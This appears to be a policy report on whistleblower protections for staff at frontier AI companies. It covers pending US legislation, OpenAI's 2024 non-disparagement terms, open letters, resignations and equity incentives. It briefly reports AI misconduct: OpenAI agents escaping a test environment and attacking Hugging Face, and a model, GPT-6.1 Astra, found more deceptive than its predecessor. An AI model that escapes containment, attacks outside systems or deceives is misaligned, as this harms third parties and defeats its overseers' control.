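The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former AI employees and contractors across the country. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect staff who report AI-related breaches of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI considers the bill's most important feature to be that it covers such dangers even when no law has been broken.

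The bill would protect employees who report to, among others, regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, and people inside the company with the authority to supervise the employee or deal with the problem. It sets no minimum number of deaths for a report to qualify, which makes it much broader than SB 53.

In case C, the words "failure to respond appropriately" could weaken the researcher's protection, because the researcher would need reason to believe both that the danger was real and that the company had handled it badly. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, argue that this wording has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and should be removed. The company could cite its tests, its safety review and the chief executive's decision as an appropriate response. This defence wouldn't always work, since the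 researcher needs only a reasonable belief, but it would be strongest where a company followed its procedure and still misjudged the risk.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department hadn't decided within 180 days, the employee could go to federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. It is less clear how a court would value lost company shares.

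The bill allows up to six years to bring a court case, but an employee apparently has to complain to the Department of Labor first. Those complaints follow the procedure for aviation whistleblowers, who have only 90 days to file. Unless Congress adds a longer period, an employee who relies on the six-year limit might miss the first deadline.

Staff couldn't sign away these rights, and an employer couldn't force a claim into private arbitration. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to follow Rule 21F-17 and also ban agreements that discourage reports. They also want protection for staff on work visas, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. They would add California's rule that a court presumes retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of certain protected reports. One of the paper's authors runs AIWI, which wants the bill to pass, but readers can see these gaps in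 the bill's text.

The bill hasn't become law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter in which 22 groups urged the Senate committee handling the bill to support it. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* notes a matching bill in the House. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

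In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Democrats won both chambers that month, and the new Congress meets in January. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends, so supporters will have to reintroduce the bill unless the protections pass before then.

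### New York, Illinois and the risk of preemption

New York already protects employees and individual contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if no one has broken the law. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, but they generally have to make a good-faith effort to notify their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include an imminent and serious danger. LawAI notes that harm to even one person can be enough, compared with more than 50 under SB 53.

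Most states protect employees only if they report a legal violation. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception, but Illinois has also protected employees who report substantial and specific dangers since 2025.

Congress could weaken state protections without mentioning whistleblowers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a federal package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with national rules. California's general whistleblower law would still protect people who report breaches of law, but a company that skipped a test promised in its framework might no longer be breaking the law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an early draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its override of state laws made it harmful overall. One of the package's authors has since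 been rewriting the part on frontier models so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### The test cases under each law

The table covers employees who work where the law applies and have reasonable grounds for their report. In the first three rows, the employee reports to a recipient that the law recognises.

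| | California | European Union | SEC rules | Federal bill (not yet law) | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case A: skipped test** | Yes, if SB 53 binds the company to its framework | Yes, if skipping it breaches the AI Act | Only if investors were misled | Only if it also breaks federal law or leaves a serious danger unaddressed | Only if it breaks a law or creates a serious danger |
| **Case B: false statement to a regulator** | Yes, if it concerns catastrophic risk or breaks another law | Yes, if it breaches the AI Act | Only if it may break securities law | Yes for a federal regulator, uncertain for a state one | Yes, if the statement was illegal |
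| **Case C: disagreement about risk** | Possibly, for a covered employee who fears a catastrophe | Doubtful without a breach of the duty to reduce risk | No | Possibly, but the company can argue it responded appropriately | Possibly, if the danger is specific enough |
| **Talk with a private evaluator** | No | Normally no | No | No | No |
| **Public statement** | No explicit protection | Yes, under strict conditions | No | No | No |

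Case B is the easiest to protect, because lying to a regulator usually breaks some law. In California, large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public can't check those summaries, so an insider's report may be the only way for officials to learn that one is false.

Employees who talk to a private evaluator have the least protection, although the evaluator may understand the danger better than any official on the list. A European company can let an outside organisation run its internal reporting channel, and a report to an evaluator in that role should count as a protected report. Elsewhere, a dismissed employee would have to rely on the company's promises or show that the company actually dismissed them for a different report that was protected.

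Evaluators' staff have a similar problem because the federal bill defines an employer as someone who pays for a person's work. METR's investigators took no payment from OpenAI, so the bill would apparently have given them no protection against OpenAI. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a developer's systems under a written agreement.

### Speaking to the public

The EU's law is the only one in the table that explicitly protects someone who goes public. An employee can do so after reporting to an authority that fails to take appropriate action in time, normally within three months. They can also go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that an authority would probably fail to deal with the matter or expose them to retaliation.

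If an employee in California sends a report to the attorney general and then gives it to a newspaper, the law protects only the first disclosure. The company can't dismiss the employee for going to the attorney general, but it can argue that it would have dismissed anyone who gave confidential documents to the press. That argument could succeed even if the report was accurate and the attorney general had taken no action.

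Gitau and colleagues want Congress to adopt conditions like Europe's, with an exception for classified information. Their proposal would also protect someone who reasonably believes official channels would be futile. That condition needs care, because many people who lose an argument think further argument is futile. A failed report to an authority, or evidence of imminent danger, would be a better test. Three months may be far too long to wait in the case of an AI release.

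### Whether the law should require a violation

Protecting only reports of legal violations has advantages. Employers know in advance which reports they have to tolerate, and a judge can compare what happened with a rule. If the law also protects reports of danger, a court may have to decide whether a researcher's view of a new model was reasonable when experts themselves disagree. Employees may also need to reveal trade secrets to explain a danger, and a company would understandably object to losing control of those secrets because one person had an unusual estimate of the risk.

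US trade-secret law partly reflects this distinction. People can't be sued under it for giving a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The researcher in case C may not suspect a violation, so SB 53 could protect them from retaliation while leaving them unsure whether they could be sued. Congress could fix this by extending the same immunity to protected reports of danger.

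The main argument against protecting only reports of legal violations is that AI can create dangers before legislators have written rules for them. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who, before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, had warned a government body that the environment might fail. SB 53's provision on dangers would have protected that employee only if they had reason to expect more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Few engineers could have made that estimate, even if they understood the weakness perfectly.

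Wider protection also has a long record elsewhere. US law has for decades protected government employees who report substantial and specific dangers. Since 1999, Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has protected workers who report dangers to health or safety, even if no law has been broken. It also isn't always clear whether a violation has occurred. Peck and the NRC read the same reactor licence differently, and Anthropic blamed some of its missed commitments on ambiguous wording.

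California's approach also gives companies an incentive to keep their frameworks vague. A large developer must follow its own framework, so the more precise its promises are, the more its staff can report as violations. A company that replaces a required test with a general promise to use good judgement reduces both its own obligations and its employees' protection.

The case for protecting reports of danger is strongest when they go in confidence to a public authority, because the company's secrets are not published and a mistaken report usually wastes an official's time at worst. A rule like New York's, combined with immunity for disclosing the trade secrets needed to explain the danger, would protect the researcher in case C without giving every employee a right to publish. Stricter conditions make sense for public statements, which can do more damage if they are wrong.

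The authority also needs to be able to act on the report. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal body has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The researcher in case C could make a fully protected report to the attorney general, and the company could still release the model.

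## Exit agreements, open letters and public resignations

An employee who has raised a concern with managers or officials without result can still speak publicly, sign a letter with colleagues, or quit. US law protects very little of this. Until May 2024, OpenAI also made it potentially very expensive for former employees to criticise the company.

### OpenAI's departure papers

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, as the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). The agreement also barred them from admitting that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

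Companies often ask departing staff for promises like these, usually in return for extra severance pay. OpenAI offered staff only the equity they had already earned, according to a second Vox report on 22 May 2024. Technology workers tend to think of vested equity as like salary already paid. A Californian employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take it back was "egregious and unusual".

Vox obtained the company's internal documents, which gave OpenAI three separate powers over a former employee's equity:

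- It could cancel vested units if the person did not sign a release of claims, which is a promise not to sue, within 60 days.
- It could reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion".
- It could decide who was allowed to sell in a tender offer.

Former OpenAI employees often had much less than 60 days to decide whether to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. One person asked for another week, and a company representative insisted on the original deadline. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

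When one former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI replaced its written threat to take away his units with a threat to exclude him from future tender offers. OpenAI was a private company, worth about $80 billion, so its staff had few other ways to sell. He might have been unable to sell his units for years, and OpenAI could truthfully have said that it had cancelled none of them.

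### Why an unused threat can work

OpenAI says it has never taken away anyone's vested equity, and no public evidence contradicts this. But the threat of losing equity could have worked without being carried out. Vox found that most former employees gave in and signed, so OpenAI had few people left to punish.

Someone deciding whether to sign couldn't tell how likely OpenAI was to act, partly because the secrecy clause barred people who had already signed from discussing the agreement. The ban on criticism also had no end date, so a former employee who gave a critical interview five years later would have put the same equity at risk again, perhaps over one fairly mild remark.

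The agreement also made it hard for outsiders to interpret a former employee's silence. William Saunders, who worked on controlling future AI systems, left OpenAI in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when people asked why. OpenAI later released most former staff from the ban on criticism. That September, Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about human-level AI by itself. He may have had other reasons to wait, but in February outsiders could not have known whether he was content with the company, being cautious or bound by the agreement.

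Some people stayed quiet even after OpenAI released them from their non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the agreements had covered hundreds of people and noted that few had publicly confirmed their release. One former employee replied that OpenAI had lifted the ban on criticism but apparently not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so they said nothing until its human resources staff gave permission.

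### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the exit agreement. On LessWrong, the user simeon_c suggested that funders reward him for refusing, and another user asked how much he had given up. Kokotajlo said the equity he expected to lose was hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

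Kokotajlo wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. His refusal preserved his right to give his opinion of OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from revealing the company's secrets.

Another forum user asked whether Kokotajlo could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Someone replied that a secret promise not to criticise a leading developer should disqualify a person from leadership or policy jobs in AI safety, since others might mistake that person's silence for approval. If Kokotajlo wanted such a job, his refusal to sign may have been worth a great deal, but only because he was willing to risk most of his family's wealth without knowing that OpenAI would soon back down.

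### The leadership's explanation and the reversal

Sam Altman apologised the day after the first Vox report. He said he hadn't known about the provision and should have, and that the company had been fixing its exit papers for about a month. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, and he took the blame for how long it had lasted.

The documents that Vox published on 22 May made these explanations harder to accept. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents, which contained the powers over equity, in April 2023. He may have signed without reading every clause, as executives sometimes do with long legal documents. That excuse is weaker for Kwon, who had signed a letter that stated the 60-day condition in plain language. Vox asked how the clauses had got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI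 didn't answer directly.

OpenAI reversed the policy on 23 May, six days after the first report. According to a CNBC article published by NBC Los Angeles, the company told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also promised not to enforce the bans on criticising the company or recruiting its staff, and said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. By that account, Kokotajlo kept his equity.

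The memo made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the person. It also didn't settle the question of tender offers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price and that the company didn't expect this to change, which isn't a promise. When US senators asked about tender offers that summer, OpenAI repeated that it did not cancel vested equity. The essayist Gwern wrote that OpenAI still had the power to block sales in July 2025. The company has since restructured, so the 2023 documents may no longer apply.

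### The complaint to the securities regulator

OpenAI's reversal in May was mainly about criticism and equity. In a letter of 1 July 2024 to the chairman of the SEC, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers made a different complaint, that OpenAI's contracts discouraged staff from going to the government. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm that represented them, lists four alleged violations:

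- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- They had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the agreements broke securities law.
- They had to give up the financial awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a confidentiality clause, fine the company for each improper one, and require it to tell current and former staff about their right to report. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected that right and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

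The requirement for consent is the most serious of the four allegations, because a regulator can't protect a source who has to ask the company's permission first. Senator Grassley (2024), who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, asked OpenAI how many requests for consent it had received since 2023 and whether it had allowed the disclosures. The answer would have shown whether staff had used the procedure or had stayed away from the authorities. The SEC does not appear to have announced any finding on the complaint.

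### Terms at other developers

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses, though on milder terms. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had never tied them to vested equity, but had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had started removing them on 1 June, about a week after OpenAI's reversal. He added that anyone who had signed one could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people who raised safety concerns.

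Someone who refuses a severance agreement gives up extra money the company has offered, while OpenAI's former staff risked losing what they had already earned. That difference matters a lot to the person leaving, but the public loses the same information if someone signs either kind of agreement.

In its October 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic promised that any non-disparagement clause would allow people to raise safety concerns and reveal that the clause existed. Much less is public about the terms at Google DeepMind and xAI. Meta still uses non-disparagement agreements and has enforced one against a former director.

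California's SB 53 now forbids frontier developers to use contracts that prevent covered employees from making the reports it protects, but the law doesn't stop a company from paying a departing researcher not to criticise it in a newspaper.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name.

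The letter's signatories argued that AI companies know far more than the public about the risks of their systems and have strong financial reasons not to share what they know. Staff could inform the public, they argued, but confidentiality agreements stopped them, and whistleblower laws mainly covered illegal acts. The signatories therefore asked companies to adopt four principles. This table compares those principles with OpenAI's position in late 2026.

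| Principle | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| No agreements against risk-related criticism, and no retaliation through vested equity | It dropped the standard clause and promised not to cancel vested equity, but made no clear promise about tender offers |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation | It has an anonymous hotline and allows reports to regulators, but offers no clear direct route to the board and doesn't list independent evaluators |
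| A culture of open criticism, including in public, that protects trade secrets | It says it welcomes debate, but staff still lack clear rules on talking to outside evaluators |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | It treats leaks to the media as misconduct unless the law protects them |

The fourth principle is the most controversial because it would sometimes allow staff to publish secrets. The signatories accepted that people should first use an anonymous process, once an adequate one exists, and should never release confidential information unnecessarily. But they didn't say who would decide whether the process had failed, so a company could reasonably worry that anyone who lost an argument would claim it had.

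Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the group for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. This is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence of danger, because readers can't check a general statement of alarm. It is less fair given that the signatories were asking for permission to provide details without being punished, and breaking their confidentiality agreements to ask for it would have weakened their case.

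### "Pacing the Frontier"

The July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had many more signatories and was less hostile to the companies. When it appeared on 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories by early August.

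In their one-sentence letter, the signatories ask the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in a way that others can verify, as Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* explains. They don't ask any company to slow down now. A developer that paused alone might fall behind, so each has a reason to continue even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. A government could help enforce an agreement that the companies can't enforce themselves.

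In Hirschman's terms, signing the letter was voice without exit, since staff spoke up without resigning. The number of signatories made this safer, because a company can hardly dismiss several hundred researchers at once. Signing was also safe because company leaders agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

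The letter is therefore good evidence that concern about the pace of development is common inside these companies. Most signatories weren't opposing their employer, however, so it is weak evidence that staff can do so safely. A petition by 1,000 employees against a particular release would be a much harder test. The four anonymous OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter probably took a greater personal risk than anyone who signed in 2026.

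### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon researched AI model training for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.

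Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully taken in what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic understood it well, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Anthropic's staff have to stay for six months before any of their equity vests. He left two months short of that and got none. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he kept a financial interest in AI, but his warning also named OpenAI, and he would lose money if it damaged the company. These facts are good evidence that he was sincere, though they can't show that he was right.

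Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. This makes his objection an extreme version of case C. He didn't accuse anyone of breaking a rule or object to any one model, so even a company with an excellent procedure for reviewing release decisions would have had nothing specific to review.

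Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public and agreed with much of the warning. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes his personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't on track to find one. He also said he considered the risk from present models low. (Some later reports gave the 10% figure as Anthropic's own.)

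Coxon and Hubinger therefore disagreed less about the danger than about what to do. Careful people may make things worse by leaving if a less careful company builds superintelligence anyway, but staying may be worse if their company's presence makes the others go faster, and neither Coxon nor Hubinger can test this.

Coxon's resignation prompted a former colleague, Benton, to explain his own. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that he had left two weeks earlier to join METR. He thinks competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that Benton wants companies to disclose near-misses as well as incidents, say how close they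 are to AI that improves itself, and let outsiders confirm that they meet minimum safety standards. A company or legislator can act on these proposals more easily than on a request to stop racing.

### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks after Coxon left Anthropic, and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between his departure and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that week.

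Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. He argued that this approach guarantees periodic failures, because the company learns from things going wrong. That may be acceptable while the failures are small, but more capable systems can fail in more damaging ways, and one might eventually do irreparable harm.

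According to Financial Express, Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. The comparison is limited because nuclear engineers understand reactor physics well enough to calculate many failures in advance, which AI researchers can't yet do for a new model. Supporters of iterative deployment could say this is why they need experience from real use. Robinson partly answered this point by calling for new science that would ensure models behave safely when nobody is watching, to be developed before companies build much more capable systems.

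OpenAI's reply that it slows down when necessary has some support, because the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared. A spokesperson also said the company was strengthening the security of its test environments and expanding its work with outside evaluators, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. But Robinson charged that OpenAI relies on finding problems late, and the Hugging Face attack supports him, since OpenAI tightened its containment only after its agents had escaped.

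Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak out was his alone. His use of a firm suggests that a well-publicised resignation takes money or contacts that many employees lack, though it doesn't weaken his argument.

### Leaving or staying

Five days after Robinson's essay, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged researchers who care about safety to leave the leading AI companies. His letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), describes how he once played down the dangers of his own research. He calls this motivated reasoning, because he believed what he needed to in order to continue work he loved.

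Employees who say they are staying to influence the company from inside may be right, but the argument also justifies keeping an interesting and very well-paid job. They can test it by writing down in advance what would count as influence and what the company would have to do to make them leave. An employee who keeps loosening those conditions probably has less influence than they think.

Staff can also lose influence while still at a company. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained more say over what researchers could publish, and that this had a "chilling effect" on work about the risks of human-level AI. He was already a public critic when he said this, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

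The case for staying is that only insiders can comment on a draft risk report, notice that a test is too easy, or tell an evaluator which results not to trust. Working at OpenAI allowed researchers to find that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor. A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date within months.

Departures can weaken the position of colleagues who stay, because a company can close a team more easily when nobody senior is there to defend it. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both leaders left, and its AGI Readiness team that October when its leader resigned, according to The Next Web (2026). The departures may not have caused either closure, since leaders also quit when they can see that a team is losing support.

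The effect of a resignation depends largely on the person's job. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure slightly reduced the effort going into the race he was warning about. Robinson wrote safety reports, and someone less worried may now write them. Bengio's advice therefore applies more strongly to people who build the systems than to people who test them. However, a company's safety work can also help it release more powerful models and reassure the public about them.

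Benton's move is a compromise between the two. He gave up direct influence over Anthropic's decisions, but an evaluator can keep some access to confidential information, and a developer's managers can't overrule its conclusions. But METR has few such jobs, and developers can still decide whether to give it access.

### What changed because someone spoke

OpenAI's reversal in May 2024 is the clearest case of a public disclosure changing a developer's behaviour. Journalists published a contract term, and the company dropped it within six days. Altman said the team was already working on the exit papers, so OpenAI might have changed the standard agreement anyway. But its representatives were still pressing people to sign that spring, and only after the documents were public did it write to former employees to release them. The publicity probably made the change faster and broader, even if it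 wasn't the only cause.

Kokotajlo's resignation alone wouldn't have led OpenAI to change its exit agreements. He was free to talk to Piper because he had refused to sign one, other former employees gave her documents, and current staff were angry when they learned what they would have to sign. OpenAI could also fix the problem easily, by deleting a clause.

The effects of the "Right to Warn" letter are harder to trace. Grassley cited it in his August 2024 questions to OpenAI and introduced his whistleblower bill nine months later. But he also cited press reports about rushed safety tests and the SEC complaint, and he had campaigned against restrictive confidentiality agreements for a decade, so the letter may have helped to direct an interest he already had.

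The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 30 July, two days after the letter, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman saying that the world might have to pace AI development and that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. In August the company announced a two-week training pause and again gave the attack as a reason. The attack may have moved both the signatories and the executives, so the pauses are not clear evidence that the letter influenced OpenAI.

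Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day, but view counts don't measure whether a company changed its decisions. Its only documented effect is a small one, on Benton, who wrote that it made him want to explain his own departure sooner. Robinson's essay came too late to have caused the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI announced a programme of outside assessments six weeks after the essay, but Altman had already promised in September to give evaluators more access.

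The effect of staying at a developer is even harder to judge than the effect of resigning. When an employee persuades a manager to run another test, the public usually never hears about it, and the manager may not remember whose idea it was. Resignations come with a date and a statement, so people can link them to later events more easily, though sometimes wrongly. Developers could make the comparison fairer by publishing how often an internal objection changed a training or release decision.

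## How company equity changes the cost of speaking up

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested and got none. Most employees with a safety concern don't want to leave, but they still have shares to think about before they say anything. Those shares can discourage them in four ways:

- **Loss of unvested shares.** Dismissal normally costs an employee every share that hasn't vested.
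- **Trouble selling vested shares.** The employee owns them, but may be unable to sell for months or years.
- **A lower share price.** If the concern delays a product or becomes public, everything the employee still holds may lose value. So may everything their colleagues hold.
- **Biased judgement.** Someone who would lose money if a model turned out to be dangerous may be slower to believe that it is.

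### What staff would lose if dismissed

OpenAI's stock-based pay averages about $1.5 million per employee, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. The company's British accounts show total staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 people, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). A few very large packages can raise an average a lot, so a typical employee probably gets less.

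Anthropic has given its staff stock options and restricted stock units. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, so it pays off only if the share price is higher. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that most of Anthropic's units vest over four years and that, until the company went public, vesting also depended on a listing.

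Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options in 2024 at an exercise price of $1.30. The amount is not typical, but the vesting schedule is. A quarter vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. On this schedule, an employee dismissed after 11 months gets nothing, while one dismissed after 13 months keeps about 27% of the options.

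Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, up from fewer than 1,000 at the start of 2025, so more than 80% had been there for less than two years. On a four-year vesting schedule, those employees would lose more than half of their joining grants if Anthropic dismissed them now.

When a company's share price rises, staff stand to lose more money if they are dismissed, even if their pay stays the same. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that staff and other shareholders sold shares at $25.91 each in an April 2026 tender offer. Anthropic listed in November at $83. Unvested shares worth $1 million in April were worth $3.2 million at the listing price.

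A new employer may make up some of the loss. AI researchers are scarce, and in 2025 Meta offered some senior recruits packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But a rival can't offer Anthropic options at $1.30, and it has less reason to be generous to someone whose last employer accuses them of mishandling secrets.

### When staff can sell

OpenAI is still private, so its staff depend on the company to organise sales of their shares. In a 2024 tender offer, they could each sell up to $10 million of stock, but only if they had received their stock units more than two years earlier. If too many people wanted to sell, current employees had priority over former ones, according to Fortune (2024). A dismissed employee could therefore keep their vested shares but lose priority in selling them.

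The limits have since become more generous. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, roughly a third of the total. In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. These sales gave many experienced employees money that the company can't take back, but the 2025 sale's two-year holding rule excluded recent hires.

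Anthropic's listing has replaced occasional tender offers with a set schedule for selling shares. Under the company's October filing, eligible employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. The schedule covers both current and former employees, so a dismissed employee doesn't seem to lose the ability to sell under it.

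After those two opportunities, most staff will have to sell shares through a plan under US securities Rule 10b5-1. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, then wait up to 60 days before the sale. Companies usually require this only of senior managers.

The timetable could affect when people speak. An employee who finds a serious problem in January would get a better price by keeping quiet until the annual results and then selling. This would probably be illegal, because US law forbids insiders to trade on important nonpublic information. But the law also gives employees a reason not to look too closely at a possible problem just before a selling date, since confirming it could stop them from selling. The advance plans should reduce this difficulty, because a tester who had scheduled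 a sale before discovering a danger could report it and still sell, though the report might lower the price.

### A formula for the expected cost

A simple formula combines the two losses that are easiest to put into numbers:

Expected cost = (chance of dismissal × unvested value) + (chance that the concern lowers the share price × size of the fall × total holding)

The total holding includes unvested shares, which an employee loses on dismissal. If the employee is dismissed and the share price also falls, the formula slightly overstates the cost because it counts the fall in price on shares the employee no longer has.

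In this example, which uses invented figures, three employees each have a 10% chance of being dismissed for raising a concern and a 5% chance that the concern will reduce the share price by 20%. The first is a new hire who has a $4 million grant and has sold nothing. The second is a long-serving employee who has sold shares for $6 million, keeping $4 million after tax, and still has $5 million in vested shares and $1 million in unvested ones. The third is paid only in cash.

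| | New hire | Long-serving employee | Employee paid in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unvested shares** | $4 million | $1 million | $0 |
| **Total holding** | $4 million | $6 million | $0 |
| **Expected loss from dismissal** | $400,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| **Expected loss from a lower price** | $40,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| **Expected cost** | **$440,000** | **$160,000** | **$0** |

The long-serving employee owns more shares than the new hire but has a much lower expected cost, because dismissal threatens only the unvested part.

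Selling shares also reduced the expected cost. If the same employee had sold nothing, their holding would be $12 million and the expected cost $220,000. The difference is greater if the company dismisses the employee and the share price falls by 90%. The employee who sold would have $4.5 million left, mostly in cash, while the one who hadn't would have $1.1 million in shares that might be hard to sell. A new hire with $100,000 in savings would have only those savings after dismissal. The formula doesn't include how much money an employee would have left, but this may matter more to a frightened employee than the expected cost.

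Employees who sell their shares so that they can speak freely can also miss out on later gains. An Anthropic employee who did this in April 2026 sold $1 million of shares that would have been worth $3.2 million at the listing.

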